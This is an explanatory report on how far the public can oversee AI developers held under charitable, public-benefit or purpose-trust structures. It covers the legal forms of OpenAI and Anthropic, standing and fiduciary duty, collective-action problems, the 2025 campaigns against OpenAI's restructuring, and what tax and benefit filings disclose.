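# Public oversight of AI developers held under trust or public-benefit structures

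## The legal forms and how each names the public

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build large artificial intelligence systems, and both have stated in writing that their work is for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Since October 2025 it has consisted of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business that the charity controls, OpenAI Group. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was founded in 2021. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of its board. Public oversight of such companies would mean that outsiders can find out what they do, influence it, and hold them to their declared purpose. Whether outsiders can do so depends first on a company's legal form, which determines who has power inside it and who may take it to court.

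OpenAI states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" in the charter it adopted in 2018 and still had on its website in June 2026. "Fiduciary duty" is a strong legal term, but the charter is a statement of principles. Anthropic makes a milder commitment in its certificate of incorporation, the document that a company files with the state in order to exist and that binds its directors. It undertakes to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

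Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, compares both with the mission of Google DeepMind, which is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". DeepMind belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. A company can evidently use such language under any legal form, so the language alone shows little about what the company has to do.

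### Fiduciary duty, beneficiary and standing

A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a trustee or director to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. It is stricter than a contractual duty, which lets each party pursue its own interests as long as it does what it agreed to do. A trustee may not pursue their own interests in that role, and a court can make them hand over a profit they made from it even if nobody lost anything.

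A beneficiary is the person, class or public for whose good someone holds property or power. Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. Being a beneficiary often does not give someone standing. A plaintiff without standing loses before the judge considers whether the trustee did anything wrong, however good the evidence.

In an ordinary corporation, directors answer only to stockholders, who elect them, can remove them, and alone have the right to sue them. Companies often pay directors in shares as well. Customers, workers and suppliers can at least bargain over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot charge it for harm or pay it for benefits. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Anthropic described this arrangement in 2023, when it explained why it wanted a different one. It argued that AI may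 produce unusually large externalities, from national security risks to gains in human health, and that the larger they became, the worse ordinary corporate law would serve the public.

### One bequest, four forms

Suppose that Ruth, a retired baker, has $100,000 to leave and wants it to do some good.

In a private trust with a named beneficiary, Ruth might give money to her friend Paul, as trustee, for the upbringing of her granddaughter Mia. Paul legally owns the money, invests it and decides when to spend it, but he must do all this for Mia's good. If he lends the money to his brother's failing shop, Mia can sue him (through a guardian while she is a child), and the court can order him to make up the loss and replace him as trustee. A neighbour who watched it all happen has no standing to sue. Once Mia is an adult, she can also agree to the loan beforehand or forgive it afterwards, which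 generally leaves nothing to litigate because the claim belongs to her.

Or Ruth might choose to benefit the poor of her town. A charitable trust is property that the trustees must use for a charitable purpose, for the good of the public rather than named persons. Paul has much the same powers as before. But the people who count as poor change from year to year, and none of them has a right to any particular sum, since Paul may properly help one family and not the next. If everyone who might have received something could sue, legal fees would use up the fund. The law therefore traditionally lets the state's attorney general sue on the public's behalf and allows private plaintiffs only by exception. If Paul lends the money to his brother this time, a poor family can write to the attorney general about it but ordinarily cannot sue.

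A charitable corporation serves the same function as a charitable trust but has directors instead of trustees. Ruth could leave her $100,000 to the town's relief society, which has no stockholders and may not pay out its surplus as profit. Its directors owe their duties to the society and its charitable purpose, and, as with a trust, the attorney general is the main party who can enforce those duties.

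OpenAI began in this form, and the OpenAI Foundation still has it. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* quotes the founding certificate, under which OpenAI was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to safe AI research. Those clauses mark the assets as charitable, and directors who divert charitable assets for private gain commit a breach that a public official can pursue.

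In the third arrangement, Ruth buys shares in a town bakery whose certificate commits it to affordable bread for poor households. The bakery is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns, the interests of those materially affected, and a stated public benefit. (California's "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a charity, not a PBC.) The stockholders elect the directors and may take the profits. Suppose the bakery ends the year with $20,000 to spare. The directors could pay a dividend, lower the price of bread, or replace the ovens whose smoke bothers the neighbors. They must weigh all three claims, which is called the balancing duty, but no rule fixes how much weight each deserves. If they put $15,000 into the dividend and the rest into cheaper bread, they have very probably done what the law requires, provided they weighed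 the claims honestly.

A poor resident who thinks the directors of a public benefit corporation have balanced competing interests badly has no remedy in court. Under Delaware's statute, the directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders with a large enough holding may sue over the balancing. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests, and it described the "legal latitude" this gave them. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company says that it is "required" to balance them. Both descriptions are accurate, because directors must do the balancing but have wide latitude over the result. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports the view of Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, that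 the real test will come when the public benefit is expensive. No company of Anthropic's size has faced that test before.

The remaining form, the purpose trust, serves a declared purpose and has no identifiable beneficiaries. For example, Ruth may want her late husband's clock collection kept wound and in repair after her death, so she leaves money in trust with Paul to pay a clockmaker. If Paul stops paying, there is no beneficiary to sue him, and the attorney general has no role because the upkeep of a private collection is not charitable.

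Judges long refused to uphold trusts for non-charitable purposes because no one could enforce them. In the English case of *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a woman had left her estate to the bishop for objects of benevolence and liberality of his choosing. The court held that benevolence is broader than charity, which left the attorney general without a role, and that no person had a claim a judge could enforce, so the gift failed. Delaware and a number of other states now allow purpose trusts, but whether such a trust effectively binds its trustees depends largely on whom its terms appoint to enforce it.

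A purpose trust can also hold power over a company. Ruth could have the bakery issue a special share with the right to choose most of its directors, and give Paul that share in trust for the purpose of keeping the bakery to its aim of affordable bread. If Paul chooses well, poor households eat better, but they are not beneficiaries of the trust, because it exists for the purpose and not for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust follows this outline. Anthropic describes it as a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company, whose trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances the three interests responsibly. Anthropic explained that PBC status alone had seemed insufficient because it did not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders".

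### A duty owed to a person and a duty that concerns a person

Anna promises Ben, who is going abroad, that she will feed his dog. Her duty concerns only the dog's welfare, but she owes that duty to Ben. Unlike the dog, he can reproach her if she forgets, and he can release her from the promise by taking the dog with him.

The law of trusts and companies makes the same division. Paul owes his duty to Mia, and she may enforce it. In the other three arrangements, people stand to benefit, but no one owes them individually a duty they could enforce in court. The charity trustee has a duty concerning the poor, which the attorney general enforces. The bakery's directors have a duty concerning the poor and others, which stockholders enforce, if anyone does. As guardian of the special share, Paul is responsible for a purpose, and the households that stand to gain from it are even further from being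 owed a duty themselves.

Lawyers do not always use "owed" this narrowly. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring before it went through, refers to a "special fiduciary duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries" and identifies those beneficiaries as the public, including the people of California and Delaware. This use of "owed" is legitimate, and it reminds directors that they hold the assets for others. But the letter is addressed to the attorneys general and asks them to protect the beneficiaries. It does not claim that a California resident could enforce the duty alone, so it fits the narrower usage on the question of who can sue.

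A duty that merely concerns someone is not always weaker than a duty owed to them. If Mia is four years old and her guardian is fond of Paul, the guardian may not enforce Paul's duty to her. A poor family with full rights to sue might never find the money to do it, while an attorney general has investigators and can demand documents. But the public does not control the claim. It cannot decide to bring the case, refuse a settlement or waive the breach, and has to rely on an official or an investor who may have other priorities.

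OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Taken literally, this would make every living person a beneficiary with a claim on the company, and no body of law allows billions of people to hold such a claim. As a description of a charity, it is reasonable, if grand, because a charity's directors must put its purpose above private gain. OpenAI was still only a nonprofit when it adopted the charter in 2018, a year before it created its for-profit subsidiary. The directors of the Foundation have a charity's duty today. The directors of OpenAI Group have a PBC's duty to balance several interests, including stockholders' returns, and the charter's phrase describes their position much less well.

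OpenAI may have moved away from the phrase. It published new principles in April 2026. Demystify's blog comparison, *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, found that they omit the sentence, along with the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to success first. A news comparison reposted by index.vn describes a more general shift, from commitments OpenAI made for itself to suggestions for the whole industry. Neither source is strong. Any change in wording would not have affected the public's legal position, because the sentence never gave anyone standing.

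### The wording of the missions

If no member of the public can claim that the company owed them a duty personally, an enforcer has to compare the company's conduct with its stated purpose, so the wording of that purpose matters. American charities describe their mission each year on Form 990, a tax return that the Internal Revenue Service makes public. Fortune (2026) counted six changes of wording across nine of OpenAI's returns.

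The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns year by year. In 2018 OpenAI dropped a passage about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing its plans openly. In 2020 it shortened "benefit humanity as a whole" to "benefit humanity". General-purpose AI first appeared in the return for 2021. In the returns for 2022 and 2023, as a scholar of nonprofit accountability recounted in The Conversation, OpenAI's mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, which OpenAI filed in late 2025, omits "safely" and the clause about financial return, and gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

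The scholar takes the deletion as an explicit sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. Fortune quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

The wording OpenAI used on its tax form after deleting "safely" was already in its 2018 charter. The campaigners' open letter, written when the latest tax return still included "safely", also quotes that wording as the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. A court deciding whether OpenAI had kept to its purpose would start from the articles. The tax form is useful evidence of what the directors believed they were doing, but it does not set the purpose, so the deletion had less legal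 effect than the headlines suggested.

The scholar's other argument is harder to answer. Neither the Foundation nor OpenAI Group now has a mission that mentions safety, so anyone who wants to hold either board to safety needs another basis for doing so. OpenAI can reply that an unsafe AGI would hardly benefit all of humanity. That is true, but safety then has to be inferred from the mission, and lawyers can dispute the inference. The conditions OpenAI agreed to with California's attorney general in October 2025 do cover safety, which fills part of the gap.

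Anthropic's purpose contains "responsibly", which at least concerns how the company works, but that word has no settled meaning in this setting either. Suppose Anthropic releases a model after testing that some experts consider thorough and others reckless. The directors can say in good faith that release was the responsible course because a more careless competitor would otherwise set the pace, and nothing in the certificate would show whether they were right. OpenAI's charter is similarly loose, since the company will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to reach the same outcome. Purposes this broad let directors respond to events that nobody foresaw, which is an advantage in a fast-moving field. But they also mean that an enforcer will seldom be able to point to a clear breach.

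### OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet in December 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a Delaware PBC, OpenAI Group | Delaware PBC on Nasdaq; a purpose trust has a special share | Ordinary Delaware corporation on Nasdaq |
| Stated purpose | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity (the same for both bodies) | To responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity | No public benefit in its certificate; Google DeepMind's mission is a company statement |
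| Who elects the board | The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time | The trust chooses four of seven, one of them subject to a board committee's consent; stockholders elect three, and the co-founders cast 50.1% of that vote | Stockholders; the founders' class of shares has ten votes each |
| Who holds the equity | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | Co-founders, employees, Amazon, Google, other investors and the public; the trust has none | Public investors, founders and employees |

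OpenAI's figures come from its *Our structure* and date from the closing of the restructuring, so later share issues may have changed them. The Foundation's 26% stake is a share in the company's value, but its power to appoint the board comes from special rights that only the Foundation has, and by OpenAI's account that power is complete. Fortune confused equity with control when it wrote that the nonprofit had ceded 74% of its control, as did The Conversation when it treated the 26% stake as a loss of nearly three-quarters of control.

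The OpenAI Foundation has so much of its wealth in OpenAI that it has a strong reason to want the company to prosper, even when its mission might call for holding a product back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its equity at about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with a further $26.8 billion in rights to shares. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, this makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States. When the restructuring closed, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also directors of OpenAI Group.

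Anthropic separated financial interest from board power. The trust's share has no economic rights, so its trustees gain nothing when the stock price rises. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google each had stakes worth more than $100 billion at that price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for the seven co-founders, including some options, that total about 1.7 billion shares, or about $141 billion at the same price. The co-founders also vote together through their own company, the Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the vote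 on most matters. A member of the public who buys Anthropic's stock therefore gets a stockholder's rights, including a vote, but cannot outvote the founders on those matters when the founders agree.

The seventh seat most complicates the trust's majority. The trust nominates this director, but Head Topics reports that a committee of the board must consent to the appointment and that the founders will probably control the committee. The figure of four seats out of seven is therefore correct, but it somewhat overstates the trust's independence.

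Lévesque doubts that any of these differences matter much in the end. In her view, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic all choose money when it conflicts with their mission, because training and running AI systems takes more capital than anyone will supply without hope of return. Comparing legal forms cannot refute this claim, because it is about how the companies behave. But the forms do affect what happens after a company has chosen money. Alphabet never took on a legal duty to serve humanity, so nobody can complain that it failed to do so. OpenAI's Foundation has to answer to an attorney general, and Anthropic's directors have to answer to trustees who can remove most of them.

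A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, registered in Nevada as a public benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped that status by May 2024, according to state records CNBC reviewed in 2025.

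## Why a dispersed public seldom watches or acts

People who have no standing to sue OpenAI or Anthropic can still read what the companies publish, write to an official, join a campaign, or pay someone else to do these things full time. Very few do. The standard explanation comes from economics, and it does not assume that people are lazy or indifferent. It runs as follows:

1. No single member of the public gains enough from overseeing a company to pay what oversight costs.
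2. Nothing pools the members' stakes, so they do not pay for it jointly either.
3. The public has no single will, so even with the money in hand nobody could simply carry out its wishes.
4. Therefore the public, left to itself, will seldom oversee the company.

Every premise has exceptions, so the conclusion is only that a dispersed public seldom watches or acts. The campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring plan in 2025 are the main exception so far.

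### A loss of ten dollars each

The economist Mancur Olson gave the first two premises their classic form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied goods that everyone in a group enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them, such as a tariff that protects a whole industry. A member will pay for such a good alone only if their own share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost. One member's share may well be that large in a small group, but in a very large group usually no one's is, and each member does best by letting the others pay.

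An invented example shows how far the collective and individual calculations can differ. Suppose a company breaches its stated purpose and the breach costs humanity $80 billion, or $10 for each of 8 billion people. Anyone may sue, and a suit costs $20 million and has an even chance of recovering the whole loss. The expected gain is $40 billion, 2,000 times the cost, so suing is worthwhile for humanity as a whole. But each person's expected gain is only $5, and anyone who sues alone must pay the full $20 million. To break even, a party suing alone would need to have lost $40 million, because an even chance of recovering that amount is worth $20 million. That is 0.05% of the total loss and four million times what each person lost.

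Learning about the breach also takes time. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to study the candidates when a single ballot will almost certainly not decide the election. Economists call this rational ignorance. Someone who spent three evenings on Anthropic's stock exchange filing to protect $10 would gain little for their time, and what they learned would matter only if they could then persuade somebody with power. This ignorance worsens the problem Olson described, since people who have never heard of a breach will not contribute to a lawsuit over it.

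One can object that people are not this selfish, since they give blood and send money to famine victims in countries they will never visit. Very little altruism is enough to make a suit worthwhile. If a woman values a stranger's dollar at a thousandth of her own, humanity's expected gain of $40 billion is worth $40 million to her, twice the cost of the suit. However, she needs to have $20 million, know about the breach, and think the suit is a better use of the money than malaria nets. She may also wait for another altruist to sue first. So altruism weakens the premise much more for foundations and rich donors than for ordinary people.

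Losses are also rarely spread evenly, and a rival company might well bear 0.05% of one. Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita reads the suit as an attempt to enforce that mission, and he recommends giving outsiders the power and the incentive to enforce such missions. He borrows the idea from James Madison, who wanted ambition to counteract ambition in government. But a rival's ambition is only loosely tied to the public's interest. Musk could gain from any result that slowed OpenAI down, even if nobody else benefited. He lost at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

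### Why stockholders manage better

The law professor Henry Hansmann, in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), defines a firm's owners as the people who both control it and receive its profits. By this definition a charity has no owners, because it may not pay out profits. That ban reassures donors, who cannot easily check what the managers do with their money, but it also means that nobody gets richer by keeping the managers honest. The same is true of the OpenAI Foundation, so members of the public have no profit to gain from watching it.

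Dispersion alone does not explain why the public seldom watches or acts. Stockholders in a large company are also dispersed, and most never read an annual report. Ordinary companies still receive oversight because stockholders have several mechanisms that make it unnecessary for most of them to act.

Suppose the $80 billion loss had fallen on a company's stockholders. A pension fund with 1% of the shares would have lost $800 million, and the suit would be worth $400 million to it, twenty times the cost. The fund could also vote against the directors and ask other large holders to join it. A person with ten shares could bring a derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Courts commonly award the lawyers a fee from the recovery. Even a 1% fee would be $800 million, so lawyers have reason to look for the breach themselves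 and finance the suit. If bad management has depressed the share price, a bidder can also buy the shares from many small holders, replace the directors and keep the gain.

The public has no vote and ordinarily no standing to sue, so no lawyer can expect a fee for representing it. Nobody can buy up a million people's interests in safe AI and enforce them together. The public also cannot count on stockholders to use their powers on its behalf. A speaker in a Lawfare discussion of OpenAI asked how often shareholders would sue because a company had favoured them too much over its public mission.

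The best objection to the second premise is that governments pool their residents' stakes. In the example, California's roughly 39 million residents would lose $390 million between them. Their expected gain from a suit would be $195 million, nearly ten times its cost, so California ought to sue for its own residents' sake, and the rest of humanity would benefit for free. But the official who decides whether to sue does not keep the gain and has many other cases to bring. Tallarita writes that attorneys general are "too busy and understaffed" to police nonprofits. A resident who wants to press the official to act still has an expected gain of only $5, and a resident of Nigeria, who would lose just as much, cannot vote in California.

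The money could instead be pooled online. Four million people giving $5 each would cover the suit, and a crowdfunding site can offer refunds if the total falls short. Refunds remove the fear of wasting $5, but people would still be tempted to let others pay, because with 8 billion possible donors and only four million needed, hardly anyone's contribution decides whether the suit goes ahead. Even if the money were raised to hire lawyers, it would not give anyone standing to sue.

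### Whether humanity wants any one thing

Hansmann also argued that shared control works best when the people who share it want much the same thing. Law partners who do similar work, for example, can run a firm together fairly easily. By this argument, shared control should be harder for "humanity", whose members' interests are about as varied as any group's could be.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has an AI system that designs medicines. Releasing it a year early would save a million patients but add a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss is 800,000 lives, so early release is slightly better. Counting the 13 billion people who would be born over the next century, at roughly 130 million births a year, raises the expected loss to 2.1 million. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born has lost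 anything, and in this example the answer decides whether the company should release the system early. The patients have the most urgent reason to take part in the argument, which future people cannot join.

More discussion may not settle such a choice, even among three people. Suppose the company could release the system to everyone now, release it only to hospitals, or delay. Amira, who is dying, prefers release to everyone, then hospitals only, then delay. Boris trusts hospitals to contain the danger, so he prefers hospitals only, then delay, then release to everyone. Chen objects to privileged access, so he prefers to delay until everyone can have the system safely, then release to everyone now, then hospitals only. Two of the three prefer release to everyone over hospitals only, two prefer hospitals only over delay, and two prefer delay over release to everyone. Whatever the company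 does, a majority would prefer one of the other options, so no option is what the majority wants. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. They do not arise in every disagreement.

Users and bystanders are also divided. A person who writes letters with ChatGPT benefits from it and can cancel if the terms are bad, but a pensioner whom a fraudster deceives with a cloned voice has no account to cancel. In a May 2025 letter to employees, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised users "a great deal of freedom" within broad boundaries (OpenAI, 2025). He recalled that many people around the company had once wanted only a trusted few to control powerful AI. The company now wants to make it available to everyone. People who held either view could sincerely say they were serving humanity, and Altman acknowledged that some people have "very different opinions".

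Nationality also divides the class. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that American-led AI should prevail over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. Not for Private Gain, the group behind the open letter against the restructuring, expected OpenAI to use this argument to defend its plan. The group replied that, instead of competing, OpenAI could offer its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American developer or the government. That is a fair answer to OpenAI, but it concerns which American body should come first. The humanity named in the mission also includes more than a billion people in China, and nobody in the exchange had asked them. OpenAI may believe that they too would be better off if democratic countries led, but they surely disagree among themselves about that.

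The public's lack of a single will matters little when the breach is self-dealing. If directors paid charitable money to themselves, almost everyone else would want it back, even people who disagree about medicines or China. An enforcer who recovered the money would not be choosing between one part of humanity and another. But the lack of a single will matters a great deal when directors have balanced real interests in a way that some people dislike, and most decisions about when and how to release an AI system are of this kind.

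### The campaigns against OpenAI's plan

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would take over running its business. The nonprofit would give up control, receive shares, and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Two groups of outsiders organised against the plan, which is unexpected given the argument above.

A coalition of Californian organisations, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, wrote to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 January 2025. The letter, from the heads of 27 organisations listed in San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), asked him to investigate and to make sure OpenAI's charitable assets kept serving the public. A formal petition followed on 9 April. More than fifty organisations signed it, including branches of the Teamsters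 and of the food workers' union, according to San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) notes that the attorney general must respond to a petition of this kind.

The other group was Not for Private Gain, which published its open letter later in April. More than thirty people signed it, including three Nobel laureates, several professors of corporate law and ten people who had worked at OpenAI.

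It is unclear what the campaigns cost, but they had backers who could afford them. The San Francisco Foundation, which led the coalition with the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, is one of the largest community foundations in the United States. Two other members, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, came out of earlier fights of the same kind. When the health insurers Blue Cross of California and Health Net became for-profit businesses in the 1990s, charitable foundations received much of their value. Under pressure from regulators, Blue Cross funded two foundations, including the California Endowment, with cash and stock worth over $3 billion. Health Net gave the Wellness Foundation $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's stock. Some of the groups on the public's side in 2025 therefore had endowments because officials had protected charitable assets thirty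 years earlier.

This is less of a problem for Olson's theory than it may seem. He held that large groups get political representation mostly as a by-product of organisations that people set up and fund for other reasons. Unions collect dues to bargain over wages, and foundations live on their endowments. Once such a body has staff and lawyers, a petition adds little to its expenses. The former employees had already learned how OpenAI worked by working there, so they did not need to make the effort that Downs said becoming informed requires.

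Some signatories may have had a stake of their own. The coalition wanted Bonta to have OpenAI transfer the full value of its charitable assets to independent nonprofits. It put that value at up to $300 billion, an upper limit because the entire company was valued at that amount at the time. A transfer on anything like that scale would have created very large new grant-makers in a state where many of the signatories depend on grants. They may have acted from principle alone, but they also had more at stake than an ordinary member of the public.

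The two campaigns also wanted different things. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* quotes Fred Blackwell, head of the San Francisco Foundation, as saying, "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit." He wanted proper accounting for the assets and an independent charity at the end. Not for Private Gain argued that no price could make up for the charity's loss of control, because its purpose was safe AGI and money for good causes would not serve that purpose. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other work.

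The difference reflects people's differing interests. A clinic in Fresno might gain a great deal from Blackwell's independent charity. A family in Lagos would probably get none of that money but shares fully in the risk of an unsafe AGI, so it has more reason to prefer the demand for control. The groups still cooperated. Leaders of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit whose staff included some of the letter's lead authors, later joined the coalition and the watchdog Midas Project in calling on OpenAI to disclose more.

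### What moved OpenAI in May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Board chair Bret Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made the decision "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Altman gave employees the same two reasons.

OpenAI had something to gain from this account, since a company looks better listening to civic leaders than being stopped by regulators. It was cooler towards the coalition ten days later, when it told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) that it valued the work of civic leaders but that their petition contained "serious misconceptions". OpenAI was also under pressure from others. Fortune (2025) lists regulators, safety advocates, competitors and Musk's lawsuit among the sources of opposition. Bonta's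 office was already investigating before the coalition sent its first letter. The Markup (2025) reported on 23 January, six days before that letter, that the office was declining to comment on "an ongoing investigation".

Investors on the other side also had strong interests. An investor with a billion dollars at stake has enough reason to act alone, and so does not face the problem Olson described. In a court filing that Not for Private Gain quotes, OpenAI said that recent investors had insisted on being able to withdraw commitments, or get their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure.

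The attorneys general probably got OpenAI to change course, because they could have gone to court to stop the plan, and the campaigns probably made it easier for them to be firm. The campaigners supplied legal arguments, inside knowledge and evidence that voters' organisations cared. Nobody outside the attorneys general's offices can measure how much that added. The same letters would very likely have achieved much less if sent to a company that needed no official's consent.

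Not for Private Gain got the nonprofit control it had asked for, at least in form, and Not for Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in the final agreements of October 2025. The coalition did not get the independent charity it wanted. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained in the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the overlapping boards of the charity and the company leave them tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". Later, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the deal, according to a statement from the Economic Security Project.

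Musk's xAI dropped its public benefit status, and nobody organised a petition or open letter against the change. In his letter of May 2025, Altman still named xAI as an example of an AI company with that status, although he was in litigation with Musk and had more reason than almost anyone to know. The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because xAI had never been a charity and no attorney general had charitable assets to protect. Still, a public without organised groups acting for it did not notice a change that a search of state records would have shown, whereas OpenAI's critics contested a plan before it took effect.

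### What opposition cost the critics

Advocacy groups can take on the work of oversight for the public, but an opponent can make that work harder. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency that Encode supported. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, reports that Encode had three full-time employees and also received a subpoena. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, got a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. By his account, OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

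OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Musk. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called subpoenas a standard way to gather information and pointed out that Encode had backed Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding. This defense has some merit, because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and a court might well want to know if a litigant is paying his supporters. But finding out whether Musk funded these groups does not require messages about a state bill or a list of the reporters someone has called. Encode and the Midas Project both deny taking money from Musk, and Johnston said he would have answered that question if asked. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission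 alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Encode refused to hand over documents, and by October 2025 OpenAI had not pursued the matter. Calvin nevertheless called it the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said insurance brokers refused to cover his organisation after the news coverage, Futurism reported. A large foundation can absorb such problems, but they use up much of the time and money that a group of three has for oversight, and anyone thinking of starting a similar group will notice. The critics still kept speaking out. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and Not for Private Gain was still publishing on the restructuring a year later.

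A company can also pay organisations that might otherwise oppose it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports grants to 208 groups, averaging about $195,000, for work such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans. This is ordinary charitable work, but a community group that depends on such a grant has a reason not to sign the next petition. OpenAI's funding of a child safety campaign is more troubling. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that several people involved in the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition did not know that OpenAI was paying for it. Nobody elects the groups that speak for the public, and if even their members may not know who funds them, outsiders have little chance of telling independent critics from sponsored ones.

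## What the public can find out about these companies

The law requires OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose a good deal, but mostly to tax officials, stockholders and buyers of shares, who read it for their own purposes. Since 2026, both companies have also given outside researchers access, on terms the companies negotiated.

### Tax returns and state filings

The OpenAI Foundation files a public Form 990 every year. The form describes the charity's mission and activities, and lists its income, spending and assets, as well as the names and pay of its directors and senior staff. Anthropic is a taxable company and does not file this form.

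A charity whose financial year ends in December has until May to file its annual return and can extend the deadline to November. OpenAI's return for 2024 came out in November 2025, according to The Conversation, and only then could the public see that the word "safely" had been removed from its mission. The restructuring had closed a month earlier, so campaigners who might have used the deletion to oppose it learned of it too late. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general does not indicate whether he knew about the deletion.

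The form also covers only the charity, while most of the work happens in OpenAI Group, whose tax return is confidential. The Foundation has to report the value of its stake in the company, but not the company's contracts or safety spending.

California also requires charities to file a yearly public form with the attorney general. The charity must state on it whether it had financial dealings with its directors or officers, or with firms in which they have an interest. This covers only the charity's own dealings, so if OpenAI Group bought electricity from a director's company, the Foundation might be able to answer "no" truthfully. In Delaware, anyone can buy a copy of a company's certificate of incorporation, which sets out its purpose and classes of shares, but a private company can keep its bylaws and investor agreements confidential.

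### The benefit statement

A Delaware public benefit corporation also has to report on its public benefit to its stockholders "no less than biennially", under Section 366 in Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. It has to make the report public only if its certificate or bylaws require it. The Conversation wrongly describes this as an annual report to shareholders and the public. The mistake is understandable, because other states typically do require public annual reports, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

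The statement must contain four things:

1. the objectives the board has set for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects;
2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective facts, under those standards, about whether the company met the objectives;
4. an assessment of its success.

The board therefore sets the standards for judging its own performance. Suppose an AI company's directors adopt the objective of giving 500 million people free access to its chatbot, and they measure progress by counting users. If 600 million people sign up, the statement can accurately report success even if the company halved its safety testing that year. A company may commit itself in its certificate or bylaws to an outside standard or certifier, but the statute does not require this and sets no specific penalty for a late or uninformative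 statement.

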